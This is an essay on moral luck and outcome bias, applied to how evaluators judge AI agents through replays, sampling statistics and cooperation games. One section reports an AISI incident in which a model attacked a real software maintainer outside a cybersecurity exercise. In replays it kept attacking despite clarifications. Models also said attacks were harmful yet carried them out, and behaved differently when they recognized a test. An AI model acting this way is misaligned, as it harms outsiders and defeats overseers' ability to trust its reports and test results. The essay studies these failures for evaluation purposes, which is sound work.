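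In another of Cushman's experiments, the partner let go of the metal but then picked up a different hot piece and got burned anyway. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people gave her less blame and punishment in this version than when nobody got hurt, although she had done exactly the same thing. Ratings of wrongness fell only slightly.

Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the person believed and wanted. When the burn has another cause, people looking for a culprit clear Jenny. When there is no burn, they have no culprit to look for, so they judge her by her state of mind alone. Anyone who investigates incidents involving AI agents could make the same mistake. Suppose an agent tries to corrupt a shared database on the day a faulty disk crashes it.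 Once the engineers have traced the crash to the disk, they may feel that the agent is blameless and overlook its attempt to corrupt the database.

### Paying for a bad roll

These experiments used hypothetical stories. In 2009, Cushman and colleagues used a game with three dice to test whether people also respond to luck when money is at stake. One player divided $10 by choosing a die and rolling it. The selfish die gave that player everything on four of its six faces, an even split on one and nothing on the last. Of the other two dice, one favoured an even split and the other a generous one. The second player could then add up to $9 to the first player's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost. Before learning what had happened, the second player had to state a response to each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out one response in ten.

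With 30 pairs of players, a selfish result lowered the second player's response by an average of $4.29 compared with an even split. Choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. The response was therefore about $2.80 lower for a player who chose the fair die but rolled a selfish result than for one who chose the selfish die but rolled an even split.

Eleven of the 30 second players considered only the result, 14 considered both the result and the die, and none considered only the die. The other five gave the full $9 every time. Confusion about the dice doesn't seem to explain the attention to results, because 28 of the 30 referred to a die's most likely result when explaining which die they expected the first player to choose. Even among the 14 who considered the die, a selfish result after a fair choice cost the first player $4.18.

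Some of the second players may have wanted to even out the money. To measure this, Cushman and colleagues ran a version in which the first player had to roll a single die with equal chances of all three results. Selfish results still lowered the response by $2.17, although nobody had chosen anything. The remaining $2.12 of the $4.29 appeared only when the first player had some control over the result. This part is harder to explain, because the second player knew exactly how much control the first player had and how the first player had used it.

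Good luck worked differently. Second players gave more after a generous result than after an even split, but the increase was about the same whether or not the first player had any control. They did not reliably reward first players for choosing the generous die instead of the fair one.

### Keeping a partner or punishing one

Martin and Cushman used their two-dice version to compare partner control with partner choice. Each group had 31 Responders, some of whom considered both the die and the roll.

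| Responders could | Considered the die | Considered the roll | Always responded the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punish | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Stay or leave | 24 | 8 | 3 |

The results fit the idea that people choose partners by their intentions and punish them partly for results, but the 12 uniform responders complicate the comparison. Nine of them always gave the Roller the full $2. One explained, "It didn't affect me, so why not be generous". If we leave out the uniform responders in both groups, people who could punish were clearly more likely to consider the roll (74% against 29%), while the difference for the die could be due to chance. If we include them, the difference for the die is clear and the difference for the roll is uncertain. Both differences were clear when Martin and Cushman added the Rollers' answers about what they would have done as Responders, but those answers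 were hypothetical.

The two groups also had different stakes. Responders who could leave were going to play a second round, so a bad choice of partner could cost them money. Responders who could punish played only once and had nothing to lose. Some of the difference in how they responded may therefore come from having a reason to predict the partner correctly, which would make anyone attend more closely to the die.

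People sometimes consider luck when they choose partners. Eight of the 31 Responders who could leave considered the roll, and students in Baron and Hershey's study were less willing to hand a decision to someone who had been unlucky.

Rollers also chose the fair die more often when Responders could leave (14 of 27) than when Responders could reward or punish them (5 of 28). Martin and Cushman suggest that people dislike rejection more than a small and unlikely fine, or that a weak financial incentive crowds out the wish to be fair, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

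### Results and carelessness

Adults, like children, may be using results to infer how careless someone was. The people who read Cushman's story did not know whether Jenny had checked that the metal was safe to hold, so those who learned that her partner got burned could reasonably have assumed that she hadn't. There is nothing to infer in the dice games, because the odds and the choice are both known.

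Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people judge an accident by its result, using stories about two mothers. Anna and Beth each run a bath, tell a two-year-old son to wait beside it and leave the room for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's son is still standing where she left him. People who read only Anna's story judged her more harshly on wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment than people who read only Beth's story judged Beth. But when people read both stories, the vast majority judged the two mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong and equally permissible. The result affected judgments about punishment more than the other judgments.

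Kneer and Machery trace the effect to hindsight. A drowning seems more likely once it has happened, so readers think Anna should have seen it coming and judge her more negligent. Kneer and Skoczen (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found the same pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 people. When the result was bad, people thought it had been more probable, so they judged the person who caused it more negligent and blamed them more.

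In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) varied carelessness as well as the result. In their story, Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although his wife and daughter are away. He goes up and finds a man in his daughter's bedroom. Depending on the version, Garmess has a gun, a bat or no weapon. If he is armed, he attacks. If not, he only calls out, and the startled man falls down the stairs. The man is either a burglar, who runs off unharmed, or the daughter's boyfriend, who had borrowed her keys and who dies.

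On a scale from 0 to 10, the 241 participants rated Garmess's negligence at 1.3 when he was unarmed, 5.1 with a bat and 7.0 with a gun. They also rated it at 5.5 when the boyfriend died and 3.4 when the burglar got away, although Garmess had behaved the same way. The table shows how much each judgment rose for every extra point of severity that people saw in the result, and how much of the rise went through their ratings of his negligence and of how far he had caused the result. (A small remainder went through how far they thought he had intended to kill.)

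| Judgment | Total rise | Through negligence | Through causing the result | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Blame | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wrongness | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

More than half of the effect on punishment was direct, compared with a fifth of the effect on blame. Most people gave a severe punishment only if the boyfriend had died and they thought Garmess had been negligent. When Garmess was unarmed, the result did not reliably affect any of the judgments. People seem to punish roughly as Michael Otsuka's view of moral luck would suggest, holding bad results against someone only if that person took a risk they shouldn't have.

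This conflicts with Cushman's finding that blame follows results about as much as punishment does. Nobes and colleagues think the wording of the question may explain the difference. They asked how blameworthy Garmess was "for his actions", while Cushman asked how much blame the person deserved, which readers could take to mean blame for the injury. A reckless driver who hits nobody is to blame for the driving but not for any injury. Anyone who asks people to score an AI agent faces the same ambiguity and should say whether the score is for the agent's choice or its result.

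People might also blame Garmess first and then call him negligent to justify blaming him. Nobes and colleagues can't rule this out, because they measured negligence and blame at the same time. But changing the weapon greatly changed the negligence ratings even when the result stayed the same, so those ratings are not just excuses for blame.

### Learning from a result or being misled by it

Nobes and colleagues doubt that the effect of results on perceived negligence is a bias. On their account, readers of the burglar version assume from the start that there is a burglar upstairs, and they turn out to be right. Readers of the other version learn that it was the boyfriend, realize that Garmess should have considered this, and sensibly update their opinion.

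But the noise could just as easily have come from a harmless visitor in the burglar version. Learning about the boyfriend alerts readers to a risk they had overlooked, and Garmess ran that risk in both versions. Readers who never thought of it have underrated his negligence. Kneer and Machery similarly note that law and ethics usually define negligence by the risk at the time of the act. So even if readers who learn about the boyfriend have good reason to change their minds, the same reason applies to readers of the burglar version, who are unaware of it.

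This suggests a remedy for people who review AI agents' actions. They could list what might have gone wrong before they learn the outcome, or look at the same log with two different endings. Nobes and colleagues report that Kneer and his co-authors greatly reduced the effect of results on perceived probability, negligence and blame by showing people both endings or giving them an expert's estimate of the risk. The effect of results on punishment shrank less.

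Carelessness therefore explains much of the effect of results on blame and wrongness, at least in stories that leave the risk unclear. It doesn't explain why people punished bad rolls, or why Baron and Hershey's students gave lower ratings to a physician who took a known 8% risk.

### Punishment as teaching

Martin and Cushman object to calling the rest a bias, because a general bias should affect the choice of partners as much as punishment. They suggest that punishing accidents is useful because people may not realize they are harming you, and they can learn from being punished to change what they are doing. Choosing a partner doesn't serve that purpose, so it can depend on what the partner is likely to do next. People don't need to reason this through. Their anger at a bad result may have developed through learning, culture or evolution because it tended to improve other people's behaviour.

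This could explain why part of the effect in the three-dice game disappeared when the first player had no control, since there is no point in teaching someone who can't change the result. It could also explain why choosing the generous die earned nothing extra, since, as Cushman and colleagues argue, behavior that is already good doesn't need correcting.

Other evidence fits the teaching account less well. Teaching should be most useful when two people will meet again, but when Martin and Cushman tried a version in which Responders could punish a Roller and then had to play another round, almost nobody rewarded or punished. The participants said they feared retaliation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Rand and colleagues ran, players had plenty of opportunity to teach each other, yet most responded to intentions. Martin and Cushman suggest that those players were choosing partners,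 because defecting early is a way of withdrawing from the relationship. That is possible, but the players couldn't change partners, and the account is hard to test if researchers can reclassify a game after seeing the results.

Even if the account is right about where the habit comes from, it doesn't justify punishing someone who chose the fair die. In the two-dice game, the Roller had no better option, so there was nothing to learn. Martin and Cushman say this themselves and add that the punishment might make the Roller less generous in future. (In the three-dice game, a second player could at least have been hoping to teach the first to choose the generous die.)

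Punishing bad results still encourages fair choices, because the selfish die produces more of them. Suppose that Responders always take $2 from a Roller who ends up with all the money. Both dice then pay an average of $2: $3.33 − (2/3 × $2) for the selfish die and $2.67 − (1/3 × $2) for the fair die. With any larger deduction, a Roller who cares only about money will choose the fair die, but one fair roll in three will still lead to a punishment.

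Responders could get the same effect by deducting a little over 67 cents for choosing the selfish die, whatever the roll. That deduction is a third of the size, and nobody who chooses the fair die pays it. Holmström's informativeness principle therefore implies that the defence works only when Responders can't see which die was chosen, but Responders in this game could see it.

Martin and Cushman also point out that a fixed habit of punishing bad results is hard to manipulate. A partner might otherwise refuse to learn in the hope that the punisher will give up, or, as Cushman and colleagues suggest, pretend to have good intentions. Neither was possible in the dice games, but feigned good intentions are a serious concern with AI agents. That concern supports penalizing results when an agent's own account of its choices is the only evidence of its intentions.

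### Intention and difference made

In all these experiments the result was either good or bad, and someone's choice had made it more or less likely. Often it is unclear whether the person made any difference. Wu and colleagues studied this with short animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue figure, which can move boxes out of the way or into it, is trying either to help or to hinder. One group of participants judged what Blue intended, another judged whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, and another rated how responsible Blue was for the result. The formula that predicted the responsibility ratings best was a weighted sum:

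responsibility = 2.7 + 0.69 × intention + 0.25 × difference made

All ratings run from 0 to 100. "Intention" means how sure people were that Blue wanted the result that occurred, and "difference made" means how sure they were that the result would otherwise have been different. If people are 90% sure that Blue meant Red to fail, the formula gives a responsibility rating of about 87 when they are also 90% sure that Blue made the difference, but only 67 when they are 10% sure.

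The weights depended on the situation. In a second experiment, the figures could anticipate each other, and Blue sometimes picked up a box as if to help and then left it in the way. Intention now had a weight of 0.38 and difference made had a weight of 0.55. The combined formula still described the average ratings best, but it best described only 14 of the 50 participants. A formula with just one of the two factors fitted the others better. The average may therefore hide a disagreement between people who care mainly about intentions and people who care mainly about results.

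Responsibility also depended on what the victim should have known. In a third experiment, some participants saw two rounds, and Red failed to learn from the first. They rated Red's responsibility for failing in the second round at 73, compared with 44 among participants who saw only that round. People may likewise partly blame a well-meaning agent for its losses if it keeps cooperating with a partner who has already cheated it.

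The experiments concern responsibility for a particular result, which is closer to holding someone to account than to choosing a partner. When we hold an agent to account, it makes sense to ask both what it was trying to do and whether it made a difference.

### Different societies and different laws

Most of these participants were American or British. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people elsewhere give intentions less weight. Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared ten communities and found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to states of mind than people in eight small-scale societies did. But the weight given to intentions also varied from story to story within every society.

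Kupfer and colleagues connect this to how freely people can choose their partners. Where kinship and obligation largely determine whom people deal with, they gain less from working out who would make a good partner and have more need to deter harm from partners they cannot easily leave. This applies the distinction between partner choice and partner control to whole societies. The explanation would also fit companies that must use a particular supplier's AI agent because everyone else does.

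The evidence can also be read another way. In one of the stories Barrett's team used, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the face. Nobes and colleagues point out that people who condemn him may think he should have watched where he was going. Villagers on Yasawa, in Fiji, judged accidents more severely than failed attempts to do harm, which could mean that they care about results or that they expect people to be careful.

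Judgments of accidents also vary with circumstances within a society. People who are distracted by another task judge accidents more harshly, even though they still recognize them as accidents. Strong political partisans in the United States give less weight to a good excuse when it comes from the other side. Kupfer and colleagues argue that people consider states of mind when the benefits of doing so outweigh the effort and the social risks. This is plausible, but it could fit almost any pattern unless researchers measure the benefits, effort and risks in advance.

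Laws vary in a similar way. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, but someone who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever they intended, and English courts can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. Many places once excused a dog's owner for the first bite, on the grounds that the owner couldn't have known the dog was dangerous, but now hold the owner liable for it too. The usual reasons for such rules are that intentions are hard to prove and that the burden should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Both reasons support making companies that deploy AI agents pay for the damage those agents cause, but a company can owe compensation for an accident even if its agent wasn't uncooperative.

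### Judging machines

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave Americans many scenarios in which either a human or a machine caused some harm. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If this is right, human raters will tend to judge AI agents by outcomes without being asked to.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found a smaller difference. They described an agent that knowingly risked serious harm, and varied whether the harm occurred and whether the agent was a person, a company or a robot controlled by AI. Their 513 participants judged wrongness and blame broadly similarly for all three, and were about equally willing to call the robot and the person reckless.

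The two studies conflict on whether people consider a machine's state of mind when they judge it, perhaps partly because Stuart and Kneer's story specified that the agent knew about the risk. Accounts of accidents involving machines often don't say what the machine knew, which leaves readers little except the damage to judge by. People may judge machines by results mostly when they lack better information. If so, showing them an agent's logs could change their judgments. Researchers could test this directly by varying how much they tell people about the machine's choice.

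Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence Brings Responsibility*, studied a system that warns a driver of danger. People gave it a share of the responsibility when it ran on AI but not when it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both as tools. The AI system also got more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed, which doesn't fit a simple rule that people are harsher on machines. Since the driver decided what to do with the warning, the system's rating depended partly on the driver's skill. Judging AI assistants this way could inflate the scores of those that work with competent people.

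### Language models as judges

Researchers also use language models to judge other agents, as the organizers of the Concordia contest did when they compared each team's strategy with its logs. These judges could have an outcome bias, since they were trained on text written by people. In *Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2024), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to repeat eight experiments first run on people. The models matched people more closely in some experiments than in others, and they tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. These results are a reason to check model judges for outcome bias, but the models tested are several generations old, and a tendency across eight experiments doesn't show how large any one effect is.

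Baron and Hershey's method would measure the bias in a current model directly. An evaluator could take the log of a dice game, change only the roll, and ask the model to rate the Roller's choice. If its average rating for choosing the fair die is 8 out of 10 after an even split and 6 after a bad roll, the roll alone changes the rating by two points, and an agent's score will depend on luck even though the model was told to rate only the choice. The two versions should go into separate conversations, because a model that sees both at once may give them the same rating, as most people did with Anna and Beth, and still be biased when it grades one log at a time.

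## What an assessment of policies requires

A policy covers every situation an agent might face, but an evaluator can test the agent in only some of them. The evaluator must choose a sample of situations, find out what the agent does in each, and estimate how far the result could be from the true average. The basic tool is replay, which means restoring a situation and running the agent again.

### Setting up replays

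The evaluator starts by fixing the situations and the partners. In a fishing test, one situation might be a lake with 60 tons of fish left, four partners who each took 5 tons last month, and a message from one of them proposing that everyone do the same again. The evaluator saves everything the agent can see, as well as the model's version and settings. If the partners are also language models, they will behave differently from run to run, so it helps to script them.

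Suppose the agent keeps to the proposed limit in 80 of 100 replays. The evaluator then changes only one feature, so that one partner took 15 tons last month. If the agent now keeps to the limit in only 50 of 100 replays, the partner's catch is the likely reason. If the evaluator had also reworded the message, either change could be responsible.

Tests that change one feature at a time can miss behavior that depends on a combination of features. An agent might overfish only when a partner has done so first and nobody can see the agent's own catch. It would then look well behaved in tests of either condition alone. But ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so an evaluator usually has to pick those that matter most for the job.

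### How many runs it takes

A cooperation rate estimated from a limited number of runs is uncertain. If an agent cooperates in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If it cooperates in 80 of 100 runs, the standard error is 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, is roughly 72% to 88%.

Comparing two agents takes more runs. Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about (the power). The number of runs per agent is then roughly

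n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a cooperation rate of 0.80 from 0.70 takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01 ≈ 290 runs per agent. Telling 0.80 from 0.75 takes about 1,090, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

These have to be separate runs, not 290 rounds of one game, because a single early defection can affect every later round. An evaluator who only wants an average can spread the 290 runs over many situations, but comparing two agents separately in each of 20 situations would take 290 × 20 × 2 = 11,600 runs. Testing many features also produces false alarms. If ten features have no effect, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

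If an agent never defects during testing, the estimated standard error of its defection rate is zero, which is too optimistic. A more useful measure is the highest defection rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no defections. An agent that defects with probability p in each run has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n runs without defecting. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper 95% bound. After 300 runs without a defection, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 defections in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a defection.

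### Replaying an attack that did no harm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. The model tried to attack a software maintainer, a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. A score that counted only harm would therefore rate this run the same as one in which the model left the maintainer alone.

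Counting actions is more informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. Across all the models tested, AISI's *Incident Report* puts the count at ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 had internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the 21% figure doesn't describe the model as ordinary customers would use it.

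In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then used replays to find out what might have stopped the model. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers restored the exercise just before a key step in the attack and edited this summary, inserting up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225 per model. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

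Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. By the 3/n rule, the chance that it would have stopped is at most about 12%. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays (12%), though with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The figures of 25 out of 25 replays and nine out of 43 original runs estimate different rates. The original runs began at the start of the exercise, and many never came near an attack, while the replays began when the model was about to carry one out. An evaluator who reports a rate should therefore say where the replays started.

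Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was more general. The table shows how often each model took an attack on an outsider to its last stage, and the main reason stated in the models' written reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Runs | Reached last stage | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
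| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 500 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its attack rate if the runs were independent. However, the runs were five repeats of each of 100 scenarios. If repeats of the same scenario always came out the same way, there would be only 100 independent results, and the bound for new scenarios of this kind would be 3%. The right bound is probably between the two.

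The two zeros may also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles and might attack more often in scenarios with fewer of them. An evaluator could check this by removing one obstacle and replaying the scenario.

### Asking for the whole strategy

These runs cost money, so one shortcut is to ask a model to write down what it would do in every case. A strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that depends only on the previous round can be described with five numbers: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. For tit-for-tat, the first number is 1, and the others are 1 if the partner cooperated and 0 if the partner defected.

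Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked language models to write complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, rather than choose one move at a time. They then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended partly on which model had written them.

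When a model writes its strategy as a program, an evaluator can easily run the program against any number of partners and read how it would respond to situations that rarely come up. If a company deploys the program, the program is the policy. But if the model will make the decisions itself, the program is only a prediction of what the model will do, and the prediction may be wrong.

The AISI replays give a reason for caution about relying on models' answers to predict their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted the exercise at the same point to ask the models direct questions. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but when it resumed the task it attacked as often as before. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would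 harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

These questions were about the facts and the rules. Nobody asked the models what they would do, so their answers were not strategies like those Willis and colleagues collected. Still, someone who relied on the answers would have expected far fewer attacks than occurred.

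Checking a stated strategy takes much less work than discovering one. Suppose a model's stated strategy is to always forgive a partner's first defection. The evaluator can run that situation 50 times. If the model forgives in only 35 runs, the evaluator should use the observed 70% in the score, with an interval of roughly 57% to 83%, rather than the stated 100%.

### Recognizing a strategy from play

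Another shortcut is to infer the strategy from the moves. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trained programs to recognize four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The training games came from artificial players whose strategies the researchers knew. When 5% of moves were errors, the best program, a neural network that reads moves in order, identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time.

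The researchers then applied it to games between language models and kept only the cases where it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for GPT-4o (34.1%) and Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%). GPT-4o got the label "always defect" least often of the four models, at 10.2%.

The 94% figure applies to players who were using one of the four strategies. A language model may be using none of them, but the program still has to divide its probability among the four, so it may label an unfamiliar strategy as whichever of the four is most similar. Dropping the uncertain cases makes the remaining labels more reliable but also removes the games most likely to contain an unfamiliar strategy.

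Some games don't contain enough information for any program, since several strategies look alike until somebody defects. The study deals with this by also listing every strategy that fits the moves. An evaluator who controls the partner can do better by scripting a single defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | C | C | **D** | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
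| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D |

C means cooperate and D means defect. Win-stay-lose-shift switches to defection after being exploited in round 3, does well from it in round 4 and so defects again. Within two rounds of the scripted defection, each of the three strategies has behaved differently from the other two. With a real agent, the evaluator would repeat the test several times in case a move was a random slip.

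### The story around the game

A policy may respond to more than the payoffs. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, introduced MoralSim, a test that presents the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game both in neutral terms and as part of a story. In one story, two AI companies can each win customers from the other by training on data that violates users' privacy. In another, business partners have signed a contract to report and share their earnings truthfully, and in the third, competing manufacturers can make a household cleaner with a cheaper but environmentally harmful process. The researchers tested nine models against partners that always cooperated or always defected. Four of the nine cooperated at these rates:

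| Model | Neutral game | With a moral story |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when the game came with a story, but the size of the increase varied widely. Claude ranked first in the neutral games and third in the stories. If an evaluator weighted the two kinds of game equally, Claude would score 44.9% and GPT-4o 44.1%, which would hide that Claude was well ahead of GPT-4o in the neutral games and well behind it in the stories.

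Backmann and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they paraphrased the instructions in two of their set-ups without changing the story. The cooperation rates of the two models they tried, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, moved by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Someone who tested only paraphrases could easily conclude that an agent's behaviour was stable, even if a new story would change it completely.

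It is debatable whether an agent that responds to the story is being inconsistent, because violating users' privacy hurts people outside the game, which gives the agent a reason to refuse that the neutral version doesn't. Responding to the language of the instructions is more clearly inconsistent, because the language doesn't change the payoffs or who gets hurt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, GPT-4o agents told to be cooperative contributed much more to a public goods game in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large's contributions were almost the same in both. A company that works in both languages should test its agents in both.

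To estimate which features mattered most, Backmann and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each agent's cooperation from the game, the story, the partner and whether a low payoff could end the simulation early. They then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The partner's behaviour mattered most for Claude, and the type of game mattered most for Llama 3.3 70B. Together, the features explained 87% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's cooperation but only 26% in Llama's. An evaluator can therefore describe DeepSeek-R1's policy in this test fairly well with a few cooperation rates, but would need to run more replays for Llama or search for features that the researchers left out.

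### Group totals and individual policies

Evaluators often run several agents together and report the group's cooperation rate. This takes fewer runs, but very different policies can produce the same rate. In a group of ten, everyone might cooperate half of the time, or five might always cooperate and five never. Both groups score 50%, but a customer who gets one agent from the second group will get one that either always cooperates or never does.

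*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* found a difference of this kind between language models and people. The researchers recreated a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and chose the one whose overall cooperation rate was closest to the human rate. Its agents reproduced the general pattern of cooperation falling early on and then levelling off. In one condition, where some players had many more neighbours than others and the connections changed every round, people cooperated 32.2% of the time on average and the agents 36.1%. But cooperation rates varied much more between individual people than between individual agents, with standard deviations of 20.9 and 8.9 percentage points.

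The agents also followed different rules from people. Their choices often changed more sharply in response to their neighbours' last moves. On a regular grid, after an agent had defected, having more cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect from the one it had on people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought the spread closer to the human one in most conditions, but the rules still didn't match.

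The study examines whether language models can stand in for people in experiments, not how cooperative they are, but its method is still useful for scoring policies. The researchers recorded how often each agent cooperated after each kind of previous round. An evaluator can calculate those rates from the same logs used to compute the group total.

### When a model recognizes a test

Replays measure what an agent does in a test, and an agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose an agent cooperates 95% of the time when it recognizes a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't, and it recognizes half of the tests. It will score 77.5% in testing but cooperate with customers only 60% of the time. More runs will not correct this error, just as they don't correct for an unrepresentative partner.

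This makes the newer models' results in the AISI scenarios hard to interpret. Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the scenario was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognizing the test.

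It is also hard to know how often a model recognizes a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The model may have suspected a test without writing that down, or the question may have given it the idea.

A separate problem is that a model may think its surroundings are simulated. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were involved. But the attacks were outside its task even in a simulation, and models sometimes state that they are in a simulation when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that this happened in 0.76% of the company's real internal use. They recommend counting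 bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that the situation is not real.

Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognized the test, since a badly behaved agent would also have reason to behave well then. An evaluator can report the rate separately for runs with and without signs of recognition, although the 2% and 45% figures suggest that the model will also have recognized the test in some of the runs without signs.

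### Measuring properties instead of games

Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that evaluators should stop using whole games as their main measure. Simple games are too unlike real situations for the results to carry over, and the famous ones are probably in models' training data. In complicated games, it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Artificial scenarios may also be especially easy for models to recognize as tests.

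Tilli proposes measuring the properties that lead agents to cooperate or not, and sorts them into five groups:

- **Basic motives**, such as altruism, spite and how much the agent values future rewards.
- **Understanding of itself and others**, including whether it can judge who is trustworthy.
- **Communication and commitment**, for example whether it keeps promises at a cost, and whether it deceives or threatens.
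- **Norms**, such as whether it notices social rules, follows them and penalizes those who break them.
- **Strategy**, which includes pursuing goals consistently, spotting deals that benefit everyone and resisting exploitation.

Whether a property on the list is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where it works, so the list doesn't describe an ideal agent. For example, an agent that is good at making credible commitments can make reliable promises, but also effective threats. Tilli also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, so a test of whether an agent can deceive doesn't show how often it will.

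The proposal requires two kinds of research. The first studies how a property affects what happens when agents interact, as in the GovSim experiments, where agents were prompted to ask what would happen if everyone acted alike. The second measures how strongly a particular agent has the property. An evaluator can test one property with many small, dissimilar tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the influence of a particular story. At least some of these tasks should also be harder to recognize as tests.

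Predicting an agent's behavior from its separate properties is difficult. A company might know that an agent keeps its promises and is good at judging others, but still need to know how the agent will treat suppliers. Tilli acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties and that they could overlook an important one. She would therefore keep using whole games to test predictions.

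Suppose we test an agent on small tasks and find that it promises to cooperate in 80% of negotiations, keeps 95% of those promises, and cooperates 30% of the time when it has promised nothing. We would expect it to cooperate in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82% of complete negotiations. If it cooperates in only 60% of 290 replays, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either one of the three measurements doesn't carry over to complete negotiations, or something else affects the agent's behaviour, such as how much money is at stake. The evaluator can replay the negotiations with different stakes to find out.

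## What an assessment of intentions requires

An agent that takes too many fish from a lake may want the fish population to collapse, or it may want a big catch and not care about the population. The log of its actions could look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator first needs a definition of intention that applies to machines.

### Acting for a reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the reasons behind a choice. In the simplest version, an agent intends an effect of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same effect.

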